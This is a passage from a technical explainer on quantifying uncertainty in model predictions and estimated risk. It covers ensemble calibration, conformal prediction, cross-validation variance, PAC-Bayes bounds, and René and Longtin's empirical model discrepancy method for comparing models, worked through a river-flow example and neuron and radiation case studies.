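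Fellaji and colleagues blame poor approximation of the posterior. They prove that with the exact posterior, more data lower this measure on average. But the proof averages over data distributed as the model predicts, so real data to which a misspecified model assigns low probability could also raise the measure.

In *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) used epistemic uncertainty to distinguish photographs of house numbers from CIFAR-10 test images. This worked well for large networks trained on many images. For large networks trained on few images, and small networks trained on many, it did worse than guessing, because the unfamiliar house-number photographs had lower uncertainty than the CIFAR-10 images.

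The last row of the table shows the remedy proposed by Fellaji and colleagues. Each of the ten members is biased slightly towards a different class, as if someone had added one invented example of that class for every 20 real ones. The members therefore disagree when there are no data, and real data gradually override the invented examples. The remedy did not reduce accuracy. However, the number of invented examples sets the amount of disagreement, much as the dropout rate does, so meeting both requirements does not show that the amount is right.

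### Testing the spread of the members

*Can We Trust Our Models?* (Hoarau, 2026) proposes a test for questions with two possible answers. The test groups cases for which the members of an ensemble give similar predictions. In each group, it compares the variance of the members' predictions with the average squared distance of these predictions from the actual frequency of the event. The average gap across groups is the expected epistemic calibration error.

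On two-class tasks made from CIFAR-10, dropout and a variant that drops individual connections did well, and random forests (ensembles of decision trees) did worst. The number of possible groups grows exponentially with the number of ensemble members, so the test needs a lot of data or coarse groups.

A more serious limit is that the test cannot show whether the members disagree by the right amount. Suppose two members always predict 0.2 and 0.6 in a group of cases, and the event occurs in 50% of them. The variance of the predictions is 0.04 and their average squared distance from 0.5 is 0.05, so the gap between these values is 0.01. If the members predict 0.39 and 0.41 instead, the variance is 0.0001 and the average squared distance is 0.0101, so the gap is again 0.01. The gap is the same because it always equals the squared error of the members' average prediction, which is 0.4 in both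 examples. The test can therefore reveal groups in which that average is wrong.

### Adjusting noise and disagreement together

Temperature scaling makes all predictions more or less certain at once. This cannot help an ensemble that is too cautious on familiar cases and too certain on unfamiliar ones. Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026), in *JUCAL*, use two constants instead. For two classes, let fₘ be the difference between member m's scores for them, and f̄ the average of these differences. The method replaces fₘ with

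(f̄ + c₂(fₘ − f̄)) / c₁

and then averages the members' probabilities. The constant c₁ is an ordinary temperature and mainly adjusts the aleatoric part. The constant c₂ stretches or shrinks the disagreement between members. The user chooses the pair with the best log score on held-out data.

Suppose two members have score differences of 0 and 4 in one case, and both have 2 in another. Their averaged probabilities are 0.74 and 0.88. With c₂ = 2 and c₁ = 1, the probability falls to 0.56 in the case where the members disagree and stays at 0.88 where they agree. A single temperature of 2 applied to the averages would lower both, to 0.63 and 0.73.

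Heiss and colleagues tested the method on ensembles of language models fine-tuned for six text classification tasks, each with the full training data and with a tenth of it. The method improved the log score by up to 15% over existing calibration methods. On most data sets, an ensemble of five with the two constants beat a temperature-scaled ensemble of 50, which needs about ten times the computation for each prediction. In all six tasks, the measured epistemic uncertainty of ensembles of 50 was lower after training on the full data than on a tenth of it, as it should be.

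Choosing c₂ by how well the outcomes are predicted avoids having to observe epistemic uncertainty directly. But it relies on held-out cases in which the members disagree. If these are rare, or if later cases are unfamiliar in a different way, the chosen value may be wrong.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction attaches intervals with a guaranteed coverage to any model, however poor. The simplest version takes four steps:

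1. Fit the model, and set aside n observations that the fit did not use.
2. Compute the absolute error of the model on each of them.
3. For a coverage of 1 − α, sort the errors and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it q.
4. For a new case, use the prediction plus or minus q.

If the new case is of the same kind as the n others, its error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all n + 1 errors. This guarantees that the new observation falls inside its interval with probability at least 1 − α.

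The four held-out flows have errors of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6. For 80% coverage, 5 × 0.8 = 4, so q is the fourth smallest error, 0.6, and the interval for a new flow at x = 3 runs from 0.9 to 2.1. For 95% coverage, 5 × 0.95 = 4.75, which rounds up to 5. There are only four errors, so only an infinitely wide interval has guaranteed 95% coverage. A finite 95% interval needs at least 19 held-out observations.

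The guarantee depends on exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the n + 1 cases is equally likely. A storm heavier than any in the data breaks this condition. If the true θ is 0.6, the prediction at x = 10 is too low by 1.0 on average, far more than q. *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* (2026) describes two extensions for changing conditions. Weighted conformal prediction keeps the guarantee when only the mix of inputs changes, if the user can estimate how much more or less common each input has become. Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès proposed in 2021, handles changes over time by widening the intervals after a miss and narrowing them after a hit.

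Gillis and Trappenberg point out another limit, which is that the coverage is marginal, meaning it holds on average over all cases but not for each kind of case. Intervals could contain 99% of the flows on the 90% of days with little rain and only 59% on the rest, and still have 95% coverage overall. Dividing each error by the model's predicted standard deviation before step 3 helps, because the intervals then widen where the model is less certain, but they widen in the right places only if the model's errors are in fact larger there.

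The guaranteed coverage is also an average over the possible sets of held-out observations. With four held-out observations and a target of 80%, the true coverage varies between sets with a standard deviation of 16 percentage points. With 1,000 observations and a target of 95%, the standard deviation is 0.7 points.

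## Why the estimated risk is left without an uncertainty

On the four held-out flows, the average log score is 0.51 for the exact posterior and 0.16 for GLUE with noise. Each average is an empirical risk, and neither has a margin of error. René and Longtin regard this as a general limitation. They write that GLUE, Bayesian calibration, Bayesian neural networks and test-time dropout improve the estimate of risk but "still do not assign uncertainty to that estimate".

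These methods leave the estimated risk without an uncertainty because they average over the models before the predictions are scored. For the storm with x = 4, the posterior for θ yields one predictive distribution, with mean 2.0 and standard deviation 0.25, so the observed flow of 2.6 gets one log score, 2.46. The other three flows get −0.19, −0.52 and 0.31, and the four scores average 0.51. Disagreement between the models widens each predictive distribution but leaves no spread in the score.

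Averaging over the posterior for θ makes the estimated risk more realistic, but the result is still a single number. A modeller who took θ = 0.5 as certain would expect an average squared error of 0.04, the noise variance. Allowing for the posterior uncertainty about θ raises this to 0.05.

Leaving out the uncertainty matters most when choosing between models. René and Longtin discuss a rule that rejects whichever of two models has the higher empirical risk. Without error bars, the rule almost always rejects one model, however small the difference. In their example, four parameter sets for a nerve cell model fall into two pairs. The models within each pair fit about equally well by eye, yet the rule ranks all four.

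### The risk that a posterior implies

Nothing in Bayes' rule prevents a modeller from computing the missing uncertainty. Suppose that future storms bring rain of 1, 2, 3 or 4 equally often. If the true share is θ, the prediction 0.5x has the risk

risk = 0.04 + 7.5(θ − 0.5)²

The 7.5 is the average of x². The posterior for θ also gives a distribution for the risk, with a mean of 0.05 and 95% of its probability below 0.078. René and Longtin's statement is therefore true of how people normally use these methods, but the methods can also give a distribution for the risk.

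The same calculation works for every method that gives a distribution over models, if the modeller treats each ensemble member as a possible truth. The table shows the results for the prediction 0.5x, with a noise variance of 0.04 in every case.

| Source of the possible truths | Mean risk | 95% of the probability lies at or below |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.050 | 0.078 |
| Bayesian calibration with a discrepancy | 0.057 | 0.09 |
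| Three GLUE runs with their weights | 0.084 | 0.115 |
| Dropout, one weight, 10% rate | 0.23 | 1.9 |
| Ensemble of networks | 0.040 | 0.040 |

Each row has the faults of the method used to produce it. Every network in the ensemble has θ = 0.5, so the risk seems to be known exactly. Dropout assigns a 10% probability to a river in which no rain ever reaches the channel.

On the held-out flows, the GLUE runs with θ = 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 have empirical risks of 0.385, 0.125 and 0.015. These are estimates for three different models, not a distribution for the risk of one model. Their spread shows how much the choice of θ matters on these four storms, but not how far 0.125 is from the true risk of the model 0.5x.

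The empirical risk of 0.125 lies above the 95% limit of the exact posterior, but it comes from only four storms, so noise could also have raised it by chance. If the model and the posterior are right, about 5% of sets of four new storms would have an average squared error of 0.125 or more, so the result is mild evidence against the model. The posterior distribution of the risk cannot reflect this evidence, because the calculation assumes that the flow is proportional to the rain and that the noise variance is 0.04. After a hundred storms, 95% of the posterior probability would lie below 0.042, even if the true relation bent upwards.

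Bayesians also have a good reason for seldom computing this distribution. Someone who trusts the posterior and has to choose between two predictions needs only the expected loss of each, because the prediction with the lower expected loss is the better choice however uncertain both risks are. The distribution becomes useful when the modeller could collect more data before choosing, or doubts the posterior. A modeller who doubts the posterior has to get the uncertainty from another source.

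### Intervals from held-out data

The simplest way to estimate the uncertainty of the empirical risk is from the scatter of the losses. The four squared errors (0.04, 0.01, 0.09 and 0.36) have an average of 0.125, which is the empirical risk, and a standard deviation of 0.160. Dividing the standard deviation by the square root of the number of observations gives the standard error of the average, 0.080.

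The usual 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, runs from −0.03 to 0.28. A squared error can't be negative, so the normal approximation fails here. There are only four values, and one is much larger than the others. The interval is still informative, because it includes both the posterior's mean of 0.05 and values five times as large.

The bootstrap avoids the normal approximation. The modeller draws four losses with replacement from the four observed ones, averages them, and repeats this many times to get a distribution for the empirical risk. Its middle 95% runs from 0.025 to 0.28. The lower end is below the noise floor of 0.04, the lowest risk any model can have, because about a third of the resamples leave out the loss of 0.36. Resampling cannot produce losses that are missing from the sample, so with four observations the bootstrap is little more reliable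 than the standard error.

René and Longtin describe a third option, simulating many test sets from a candidate model and computing the empirical risk on each. If θ = 0.5 is exactly right, the average squared error over four storms is between 0.005 and 0.11 in 95% of the simulations. The observed error of 0.125 is just above this range.

All three calculations keep the fitted model fixed and vary only the test storms. The standard error and the bootstrap use the observed losses, so they do not need the model to be right. The simulation shows how much chance variation in the test storms matters if the model is right.

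### Cross-validation

With only eight observations, holding out data leaves few for fitting the model. In cross-validation, the modeller divides the data into K groups, called folds, fits the model to all folds but one, and scores it on the fold left out. The modeller repeats this K times, leaving out a different fold each time, so that every observation is used once for testing. If each fold contains a single observation, the method is called leave-one-out.

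For the four fitting storms, leave-one-out gives squared errors of 0.043, 0.053, 0.082 and 0.046. Their average is 0.056, and the standard error calculated as before is only 0.009. This standard error is far too small because the four errors happen to be nearly equal in size. If the true noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, the leave-one-out average varies between sets of four storms with a standard deviation of 0.052, about six times that standard error.

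Such intervals can also be systematically too narrow. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, fitted a classifier to 90 simulated observations with 1,000 input variables, only four of which mattered. Intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time, and needed to be about 1.6 times as wide.

The errors are not independent, because each observation helps to train the models that the other observations test. With n observations, the variance of the cross-validation average is

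a₁/n + a₂(n/K − 1)/n + a₃(n − n/K)/n

Here a₁ is the variance of a single error, a₂ the covariance of two errors in the same fold, and a₃ the covariance of two errors in different folds. The usual standard error includes only the first term. In an example from Bates and colleagues, the true variance was 2.65 times what that term gives. With 90 observations there are so many pairs of errors that a correlation of about 0.02 between every pair is enough to produce this factor. A modeller would not notice such a weak correlation. Bengio and Grandvalet also proved in 2004 that a single run of cross-validation cannot give an unbiased estimate of the variance.

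A user of the river model cares about the risk of the fit at hand, θ = 0.5. Bates and colleagues also prove that, for linear regression with normal noise, cross-validation instead estimates the average risk of models fitted to many data sets of the same size.

The river example illustrates this theorem. If all four flows had been higher by 0.1x, the fit would be 0.6 instead of 0.5, but every leave-one-out error would be the same, because the observation and the prediction would both have risen by 0.1x. We therefore cannot tell from the estimate of 0.056 whether this fit is close to the true θ. If the fit were off by 0.1, its risk would be 0.115. Bates and colleagues point out that, for estimating the risk of one's own model, the cross-validation result from someone else's data set with the same inputs would be just as good.

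This matters less when a model has few parameters and there is a lot of data, because all the fits are nearly the same. For smaller data sets, Bates and colleagues propose nested cross-validation, which repeats cross-validation inside many subsets of the data and compares each inner estimate with the errors on observations left outside the subset. The differences show how far a cross-validation estimate typically is from the risk of a fitted model. In many of their examples the resulting intervals had approximately the right coverage, but the method requires many more fits.

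*A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* (O'Connell and Speiser, 2026) gives an exact formula for the variance, separating each observation's role as a test case from its role as training data. It also shows which common intervals omit part of that variance. Formulas that treat the model as fixed count only the uncertainty from the test cases. The interval proposed by Bayle et al. (2020) covers the average performance of the K models from one run, while a result by Austern and Zhou (2020) concerns the expected performance of the fitting procedure and includes the variation between fitted models.

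The formula implies that repeatedly splitting the data at random adds noise, because some observations serve as test cases more often than others. K-fold cross-validation avoids this by testing on every observation equally often. O'Connell and Speiser prove that, for a given training set size, dividing the data into folds has the smallest possible variance to a first approximation, while repeated random splitting and bootstrap versions of cross-validation do not.

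### Comparing two models

Comparing two models requires an interval for the difference between their risks, which is often narrower than the intervals for the risks themselves because both models are evaluated on the same storms. In the river example, the average log scores of the exact posterior and of GLUE with noise differ by 0.36 before rounding. The standard error of this difference is 0.37, compared with 0.67 for the exact posterior's score alone. GLUE's lead is about one standard error, which is too little evidence to reject either method.

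Bayesian statisticians often make such comparisons with leave-one-out cross-validation and a normal approximation for the difference. Their software reports a standard error for a single model's score and for the difference between two models. René and Longtin's remark therefore applies to the ensemble methods, but not to all the tools that Bayesians use alongside them. Aki Vehtari (2020) writes in *more limitations of cross validation and actionable recommendations* that researchers have used the normal approximation since at least the 1980s, with surprisingly little theory about when it is valid.

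*Uncertainty in Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation Based Model Comparison* (Sivula, Magnusson and colleagues, 2020) supplied some of that theory. According to Vehtari's summary in *Uncertainty in Bayesian LOO-CV Model Comparison* (2025), the stated uncertainty can be wrong when the two models make very similar predictions, when the models are misspecified, or when there are few data. All three conditions are common in the problems people use ensembles for. Two behavioural runs of a catchment model make similar predictions almost by definition, and the model's equations are usually wrong in some respect.

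A note on the revised paper, *Revised Uncertainty in Bayesian leave-one-out cross-validation based model comparison*, explains the interval as a posterior distribution for the unknown difference in performance, which requires a model of the future data. Sivula and colleagues use a flat Dirichlet process, which assumes as little as possible. It treats future data as repeats of the cases already observed, in unknown proportions, with all proportions equally probable. For the river, every future storm would be a copy of one already seen, so the model excludes a storm with x = 10 or a new rain gauge.

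### PAC-Bayes bounds

Statistical learning theory offers a guarantee instead of an interval. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", and PAC-Bayes bounds apply to a distribution q over models, such as a posterior. Futami, Iwata and colleagues (2022), in *Excess risk analysis for epistemic uncertainty with application to variational inference*, give a typical form:

average risk ≤ average training loss + KL(q ‖ prior)/λ + c

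Both averages are over models drawn from q and over possible training sets. The constants λ and c are positive. The allowance for overfitting grows as the data move q further from the prior.

With the log loss and λ equal to the number of observations, the first two terms are the negative of the variational bound from Bayesian neural networks, divided by the number of observations. For the river with a standard normal prior, the training loss is −0.16 and the divergence is 2.94. After four storms the penalty is 2.94/4 = 0.73, so the risk is at most 0.57 plus c. If 400 storms followed the same pattern, the penalty would fall to 0.013.

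Unlike the risk that a posterior implies, such a bound holds for data from any source, even if the model is wrong. The distribution q need not be the exact posterior, so the bound also covers variational approximations. But it limits the risk only from above, and for a large network the limit can be too high to be useful. If each of a million weights adds 1 to the divergence and there are 50,000 training images, the penalty is 20, whereas guessing at random among ten classes has a log loss of only 2.3.

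The bound also assumes, as the standard error does, that new data come from the same source as the training data.

### Epistemic uncertainty as excess risk

Some theorists define epistemic uncertainty in terms of risk. They identify aleatoric uncertainty with the Bayes risk, which is the lowest risk any prediction rule could reach. The rest of a model's risk is the excess risk, which comes from not knowing enough.

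For the river, the posterior's mean risk of 0.05 splits into a Bayes risk of 0.04 and an excess risk of 0.01. The excess risk equals the posterior variance of the predicted average flow, averaged over the four rainfalls. Futami and colleagues prove that, under squared loss, the excess risk of the averaged prediction at a given input equals the variance of the members' predictions there if the future data come from the model itself with parameters drawn from q. With the log loss, the excess risk equals the entropy measure of disagreement that Fellaji and colleagues used. The usual measures of disagreement can therefore be read as excess risk, provided that the model is right.

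Suppose that some parameter value gives the correct average flow for every x, but nobody knows which. The variance of the members can then understate the excess risk of a member drawn at random but cannot overstate it, and the shortfall is the excess risk of the averaged prediction. A small variance therefore does not prove that the excess risk is small. On the held-out flows, the estimated excess risk of the averaged prediction is 0.125 − 0.04 = 0.085, whereas the posterior implies 0.01.

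The estimate of 0.085 has a standard error of 0.080, the same as that of the empirical risk, so a true excess of 0.01 is still possible. The estimate also depends on the Bayes risk, which is known to be 0.04 only because the example fixes the noise in advance. Because the Bayes risk is unknown for real data, Futami and colleagues call the excess risk impractical for measuring epistemic uncertainty. They use it instead to design a training objective that controls both the prediction error and the members' disagreement. In their experiments, this objective gave better epistemic uncertainty than existing variational methods. Defining epistemic uncertainty as excess risk puts it on the same scale as risk, but the excess risk is again a single number with no error bar.

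### More data and the next experiment

The standard error falls with the square root of the number of test cases. If the losses keep a standard deviation of 0.16, the standard error is 0.080 after four storms, 0.008 after 400 and 0.0008 after 40,000. Bootstrap distributions, distributions from simulated test sets and cross-validation intervals narrow in the same way. René and Longtin point out that with unlimited data the bootstrap and simulated distributions collapse to a single value, however badly the model fits.

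Leaving the estimated risk without an uncertainty is correct within one fixed set of conditions. The risk of a fitted model is then a definite number that can be determined exactly from enough storms, even if the equations are wrong. But scientists seldom reproduce the conditions perfectly when they repeat an experiment. René and Longtin call such replications non-stationary, and their laboratory examples include noise levels and input currents that change between trials.

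Suppose that with the rain gauge as currently installed, the flow is 0.6 times the recorded rain. The prediction 0.5x then has a risk of 0.115, and a very long record would confirm this to three decimal places. If a technician reinstalls the gauge and it catches slightly more of the rain, the factor might fall to 0.55 and the risk to 0.059. If it catches less, the factor might rise to 0.65 and the risk to 0.209. Reporting the risk as 0.115 with an error of 0.001 would therefore be correct for the current installation but would greatly understate the uncertainty for the next one.

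Comparisons between models can become overconfident in the same way. René and Longtin used Planck's formula to simulate measurements of a hot body's radiation, then compared it with the Rayleigh–Jeans formula at long wavelengths, where the two nearly agree. Both candidate models described the noise slightly wrongly. In one series with little noise, 4,096 measurements favoured Planck's formula by a likelihood ratio of about 90 million to one. With 32,768 measurements, the ratio favoured the wrong formula by about 300 million to one, so the larger sample made the evidence look stronger without making it more reliable.

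A modeller with records from several gauges or laboratories can compute the empirical risk separately for each record and use the spread between them as the uncertainty. If three installations gave risks of 0.059, 0.115 and 0.209, the third decimal place would clearly be meaningless. Adding more storms from one installation would not help, because the number of installations limits the precision.

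Often the modeller has only one record and must infer from it how much the risk might change in the next experiment. René and Longtin base their estimate on the mismatch between the losses the model predicts for itself and its losses on real data.

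## Computing a distribution for the risk of a fitted model

René and Longtin start from one fitted model and one set of held-out observations, and compute a whole range of possible values for the model's risk:

1. Compute the model's loss on each held-out observation and sort the losses from lowest to highest. The sorted losses form a quantile function q\*(Φ), which gives, for each share Φ between 0 and 1, the loss that this share of the observations does not exceed.
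2. Simulate a large data set from the model itself, compute the model's losses on it and sort them too. This gives a second quantile function, q̃(Φ), for a world in which the model is exactly right.
3. Take the gap between the two curves, δ(Φ) = |q̃(Φ) − q\*(Φ)|. René and Longtin call it the empirical model discrepancy, or EMD.
4. Draw many random quantile functions around q\*, which vary more where the gap is larger. A factor c sets how much a given gap counts.
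5. Compute the area under each random curve. Each area is one possible value of the risk.

The last step works because the average of any random quantity equals the area under its quantile function:

risk = ∫ q(Φ) dΦ, with Φ running from 0 to 1

Each observation yields a single loss, so the curves are one-dimensional however complicated the data are. A model of images therefore needs no more test cases for a good curve than a model of river flow. Discrepancy here means a difference between two losses, whereas for Kennedy and O'Hagan it means the error in the predicted flow at each value of the rain.

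### The two curves for the river

For the model 0.5x with a noise of 0.2, take the negative log-likelihood as the loss. If the model were right, the loss would be −0.69 + z²/2, where z is a standard normal number. With L observations, the i-th smallest loss belongs at Φ = i/(L + 1), so the four held-out flows give these values:

| Share Φ | Loss on held-out flows | Loss on data from the model | Gap |
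|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.57 | −0.66 | 0.09 |
| 0.4 | −0.19 | −0.55 | 0.36 |
| 0.6 | 0.43 | −0.34 | 0.77 |
| 0.8 | 3.81 | 0.13 | 3.68 |

The held-out losses average 0.87, and a correct model would average −0.19. Most of the difference comes from the flow of 2.6 at x = 4, which lies three standard deviations from the prediction.

Noise alone does not create a gap. A river with very irregular flows has large losses, but a model that describes the irregularity correctly predicts equally large ones. The gap comes from errors in the model and chance variation in a small sample, and only the chance variation fades as the record grows. If the flow is really 0.6 times the recorded rain, the gap at Φ = 0.5 settles at 0.60 as the modeller adds storms, while the standard error and the bootstrap interval shrink toward zero.

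### From misfit to variation between replications

To turn a gap into an uncertainty, René and Longtin assume that a model captures the part of an experiment that scientists understand and control. The model's errors then reflect uncontrolled conditions, which may change when someone repeats the experiment. More precisely, the difference between a model's loss curves in two replications should be proportional to the gap δ in the one available replication.

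This assumption is plausible for the reinstalled rain gauge. A slightly misinstalled gauge causes a misfit now and will probably cause a different one after the next installation. But the assumption can fail, because the gap can understate or overstate how much the risk varies. When the gauge catches only 80% of the rain, the fitted θ = 0.5 predicts perfectly apart from the noise, so a long record shows no gap and the risk seems certain to be −0.19, although an accurate gauge would raise it to 0.75. If flow rises faster than rain in the same way in every replication, the gap is large but the risk does not vary.

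A large noise term can also hide the misfit. When the flow is 0.6 times the rain, the errors of the prediction 0.5x have a typical size of 0.34. If the modeller also fits the noise and sets it to 0.34, the gap at Φ = 0.5 falls from 0.60 to 0.06. The predicted flows are as wrong as before, but the random curves now vary much less around that point.

### Drawing the random curves

Each random curve must be a valid quantile function, so it can never fall as Φ rises. For example, the loss that 60% of cases stay below cannot be smaller than the loss that 40% stay below. Adding independent noise to each point of q\* would almost certainly make the curve fall somewhere. The area under the curve must also be finite.

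René and Longtin's third requirement is that the uncertainty at each point depend only on the gap there, since the observations arrive in no particular order. The simplest way to build a rising curve, starting at Φ = 0 and adding random positive steps, does not meet this requirement. The uncertainty would accumulate along the way and be largest for the highest losses only because they come last.

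They found no existing random process that met all their requirements, so they constructed one, the hierarchical beta process. It draws the two ends of the curve first, from normal distributions centred on the observed ends with variance cδ². It then fills in the middle:

1. Take the total rise between the two ends and split it at random into a part below Φ = 0.5 and a part above. Both parts are positive, so the curve cannot fall.
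2. Split each of these parts in the same way at Φ = 0.25 and Φ = 0.75.
3. Continue halving. The computed risk settles after about eight rounds, which divide the curve into 256 pieces.

The fraction that goes to the lower part comes from a beta distribution, which covers the numbers between 0 and 1. Its parameters α and β are chosen so that the logarithm of the ratio between the lower and the upper part has a mean equal to its value in the observed curve and a variance of 2cδ². René and Longtin first considered matching the mean and variance of the fraction itself, but the solutions were unstable because a fraction close to 0 or 1 has little room to vary.

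In the first split for the river, we fix the ends of the curve at the lowest and highest losses, −0.57 and 3.81, for simplicity. The observed curve passes through 0.12 at Φ = 0.5, so it rises by 0.69 in the lower half and 3.69 in the upper half, a ratio of 0.19. The gap at Φ = 0.5 is 0.59. With c = 1/4, the logarithm of the ratio has a standard deviation of 0.41, so the ratio typically lies between 0.12 and 0.28, and the random curve passes between −0.09 and 0.40 at Φ = 0.5. If straight lines connect the three points, the area under the curve ranges from 0.77 to 1.01, around the empirical risk of 0.87.

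Letting the upper end vary too, with the gap of 3.68 from the table, raises the standard deviation of the risk to about 0.6, so a single flow accounts for most of the spread. The ordinary standard error of the average loss on these four storms is larger, at 1.0, so this spread does not cover even the chance variation in the test storms. René and Longtin acknowledge that their method handles sample size only implicitly, through the gap, and leave a proper treatment to future work. Their examples mostly use thousands of observations.

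The formula also restricts the choice of loss more than René and Longtin suggest. They allow any loss that the modeller can compute observation by observation. But the variance of a logarithm has no unit, so the gap should not have one either. The log loss meets this requirement, because a change of unit shifts both curves by the same amount and leaves the gap unchanged. Squared error does not meet it. If the modeller records the same flows in units one tenth the size, every gap becomes a hundred times larger and the random curves vary far more.

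### The rejection rule

With a risk distribution for each of two models, A and B, the modeller compares every value drawn for A with every value drawn for B. The share of pairs in which A has the lower value estimates P(R_A < R_B), the probability that A has the lower risk. About a hundred curves per model are usually enough. For a threshold ε between 0.5 and 1, the rule is:

- reject B if P(R_A < R_B) > ε
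- reject A if P(R_A < R_B) < 1 − ε
- keep both otherwise

With ε = 0.9, a model is rejected only if a competitor has a lower risk with a probability above 90%. René and Longtin compare choosing ε to choosing a significance level. The result is the set of all remaining models, and their predictions are not averaged. This follows the geophysicist Albert Tarantola's proposal that scientists collect many candidate models, reject those that fail and interpret the rest individually.

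A shorter statement of the rule in the same paper has "< ε" where the three-way rule has "< 1 − ε". With ε = 0.9, the shorter version could reject a model that has an 89% chance of being the better one. It is probably a mistake, since the rest of the paper agrees with the three-way rule. However, it usefully requires the rejected model to have the higher empirical risk, so a skewed risk distribution can't cause the model with the lower measured average to be rejected.

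The modeller does not need to compare every pair of models. If model A beats model B and B beats model C, each with a probability above √ε, then A beats C with a probability above ε. For ε = 0.9, √ε is about 0.95.

Comparing all pairs of values treats the two risks as independent, but a change in the experiment often affects both models alike. After the three gauge installations from the previous section, the prediction 0.5x has risks of 0.059, 0.115 and 0.209 under squared error, and 0.45x has risks of 0.115, 0.209 and 0.340. The first prediction has the lower risk after every installation, but in only six of the nine possible pairs of values. Its risk is equal in two pairs and higher in one. In such cases the method understates how reliably one model beats the other, so it is cautious but less able to tell models apart.

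### Four models of one nerve cell

René and Longtin tested the method on the lateral pyloric neuron, a cell in the lobster circuit from the first section. Prinz and colleagues had found five parameter sets that reproduce the neuron's behaviour but differ in how easily various electric currents pass through its membrane.

René and Longtin used one parameter set to simulate the "real" recording. They drove the cell with a simulated pacemaker neuron and a random input current, added measurement noise and rounded the voltage as a digital recorder would. The other four sets were the candidates, A to D, so none was exactly right. By eye, A and B resemble the recording more than C and D.

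The table gives the probability that the model in each row has a lower risk than the model in each column, with c = 1/4:

| Model | Lower than A | Lower than B | Lower than C | Lower than D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.483 | 0.846 | 0.821 |
| B | 0.517 | – | 0.972 | 0.940 |
| C | 0.154 | 0.028 | – | 0.463 |
| D | 0.179 | 0.060 | 0.537 | – |

With ε = 0.9, the rule rejects C and D based on their comparison with B and keeps A and B, which matches the visual impression. With ε = 0.95, it also keeps D. Model A is about as good as B but beats C and D less reliably, which suggests that its risk distribution is wider.

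### Choosing c with simulated experiments

The gap shows where the curves should vary, but the data do not determine how much, so the modeller has to choose c. René and Longtin do this by simulating replications:

1. Pick two candidate models and describe how conditions might vary between replications, for instance by giving the strength of the noise a probability distribution.
2. Draw one set of conditions, simulate an experiment under them and compute P(R_A < R_B) with a given c.
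3. Find out which model really has the lower risk under these conditions. This is possible because the modeller knows how the data arose.
4. Repeat many times, group the experiments with similar computed probabilities and count how often A was really better in each group.

A suitable c gives probabilities that are not overconfident. For example, A should be better in at least 80% of the experiments with a computed probability of 0.8. René and Longtin accept probabilities that are too close to 0.5, because they consider it worse to reject the better model than to keep both.

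The neuron test varied the type and strength of the measurement noise and the strength and duration of the fluctuations in the input current. Two settings for each of these four factors gave 16 combinations. The test ran 512 simulated experiments for each of three pairs of models under each combination, or 24,576 in total, each with 4,000 data points.

For c between 2⁻⁴ (about 0.06) and 1, the probabilities were mostly not overconfident, and they rose and fell with the actual frequencies. When c reached 4 or more, this relation began to reverse, because a curve that is not allowed to decrease has limited room to vary. Some overconfidence remained even for c between 2⁻⁴ and 1. René and Longtin attribute part of it to their loss, which penalizes mistimed nerve impulses so heavily that models with few impulses tend to score better.

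In a separate calibration with models of radiation, the usable range of c was wider, from 2⁻⁶ to 8. Almost every computed probability was 0 or 1 when c was 2⁻⁹ or below, and the probabilities gave almost no information about which model was better when c was 64 or above.

Different values of c within the usable range still give different probabilities. In one comparison, c = 1/8 gave 80% and c = 1 gave 60%, so a threshold of 75% would reject a model with c = 1/8 and keep it with c = 1. René and Longtin regard both results as valid, like a 90% and a 95% confidence interval from the same data. They suggest starting with c = 1, which is cautious, and running simulations only if the first results justify the effort. A laboratory could also calibrate c once for its equipment and use that value in all its projects.

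The calibration accounts only for the variations that the modeller includes. If the simulated replications change the noise but the next laboratory uses a different type of sensor, the chosen c may be too small.

René and Longtin also tested whether the gap is necessary by trying a simpler criterion, the probability that a randomly drawn loss of model A is lower than one of model B, with some added noise in place of c. In five of the six neuron comparisons, the actual frequencies were near 50% when this criterion took its most extreme values, so those values did not show which model was better. The losses alone mostly reflect the randomness of the data, and adjusting the added noise did not help.

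### Planck and Rayleigh–Jeans

The second example is the previous section's comparison of Planck's formula with the Rayleigh–Jeans formula. René and Longtin generated the data by simulating random photon counts, like those of a real detector, while both candidates assumed normally distributed noise. In some simulations they also gave the detector a constant bias that neither candidate included.

At long wavelengths and with a biased detector, both formulas fitted equally well and their risk distributions overlapped. Without the bias, Planck's formula almost matched the data, and its risk distribution shrank nearly to a point. At visible wavelengths, Planck's formula clearly fitted better. The width of a distribution therefore depends on how well the model fits, and its position depends on the loss.

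The comparison with the likelihood ratio is clearest when the data set grows. The table gives results for measurements with little noise and no bias, with c = 0.5. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the data are under Planck's formula, and the last column is the probability that Planck's formula has the lower risk.

| Wavelengths (micrometres) | Measurements | Likelihood ratio | Probability of lower risk |
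|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to 1,000 | 512 | 10⁴·⁶ | 0.69 |
| 20 to 1,000 | 4,096 | 10⁷·⁹ | 0.71 |
| 20 to 1,000 | 32,768 | 10⁻⁸·⁵ | 0.66 |
| 15 to 30 | 512 | 10²·⁶ | 0.9998 |
| 15 to 30 | 4,096 | 10⁴⁷ | 0.99 |
| 15 to 30 | 32,768 | 10³⁴⁹ | 0.98 |

In the wide window, where the likelihood ratio eventually favours the wrong formula, the probability stays near 0.7, too low to reject either formula at any usual threshold. In the narrow window, where the formulas differ more, the probability is at least 0.98 for every sample size. Both analyses favour Planck's formula in this window, but the likelihood ratio of 10³⁴⁹ implies more certainty than any real detector could justify.

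The supplement to the preprint also lists Bayes factors for these data, all between 0.9 and 1.3. These values are hard to reconcile with likelihood ratios as large as 10³⁴⁹ unless the prior excluded realistic noise levels, so they are poor evidence about Bayes factors in general. The comparison in the main paper is a better guide because the log evidence there behaves as expected.

### Other criteria for choosing between models

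Scientists already have several standard criteria for model selection, and René and Longtin compared five of them with their own on the radiation data. The criteria differ in what they allow to vary:

| Criterion | Basis | What varies |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes factor | Ratio of the two models' evidence p(D) | Parameters, over the prior |
| Bayesian information criterion (BIC) | Approximation to the log evidence | Parameters, over the prior |
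| Akaike information criterion (AIC) | Best log-likelihood, minus a penalty for each parameter | Training and test data from the same process |
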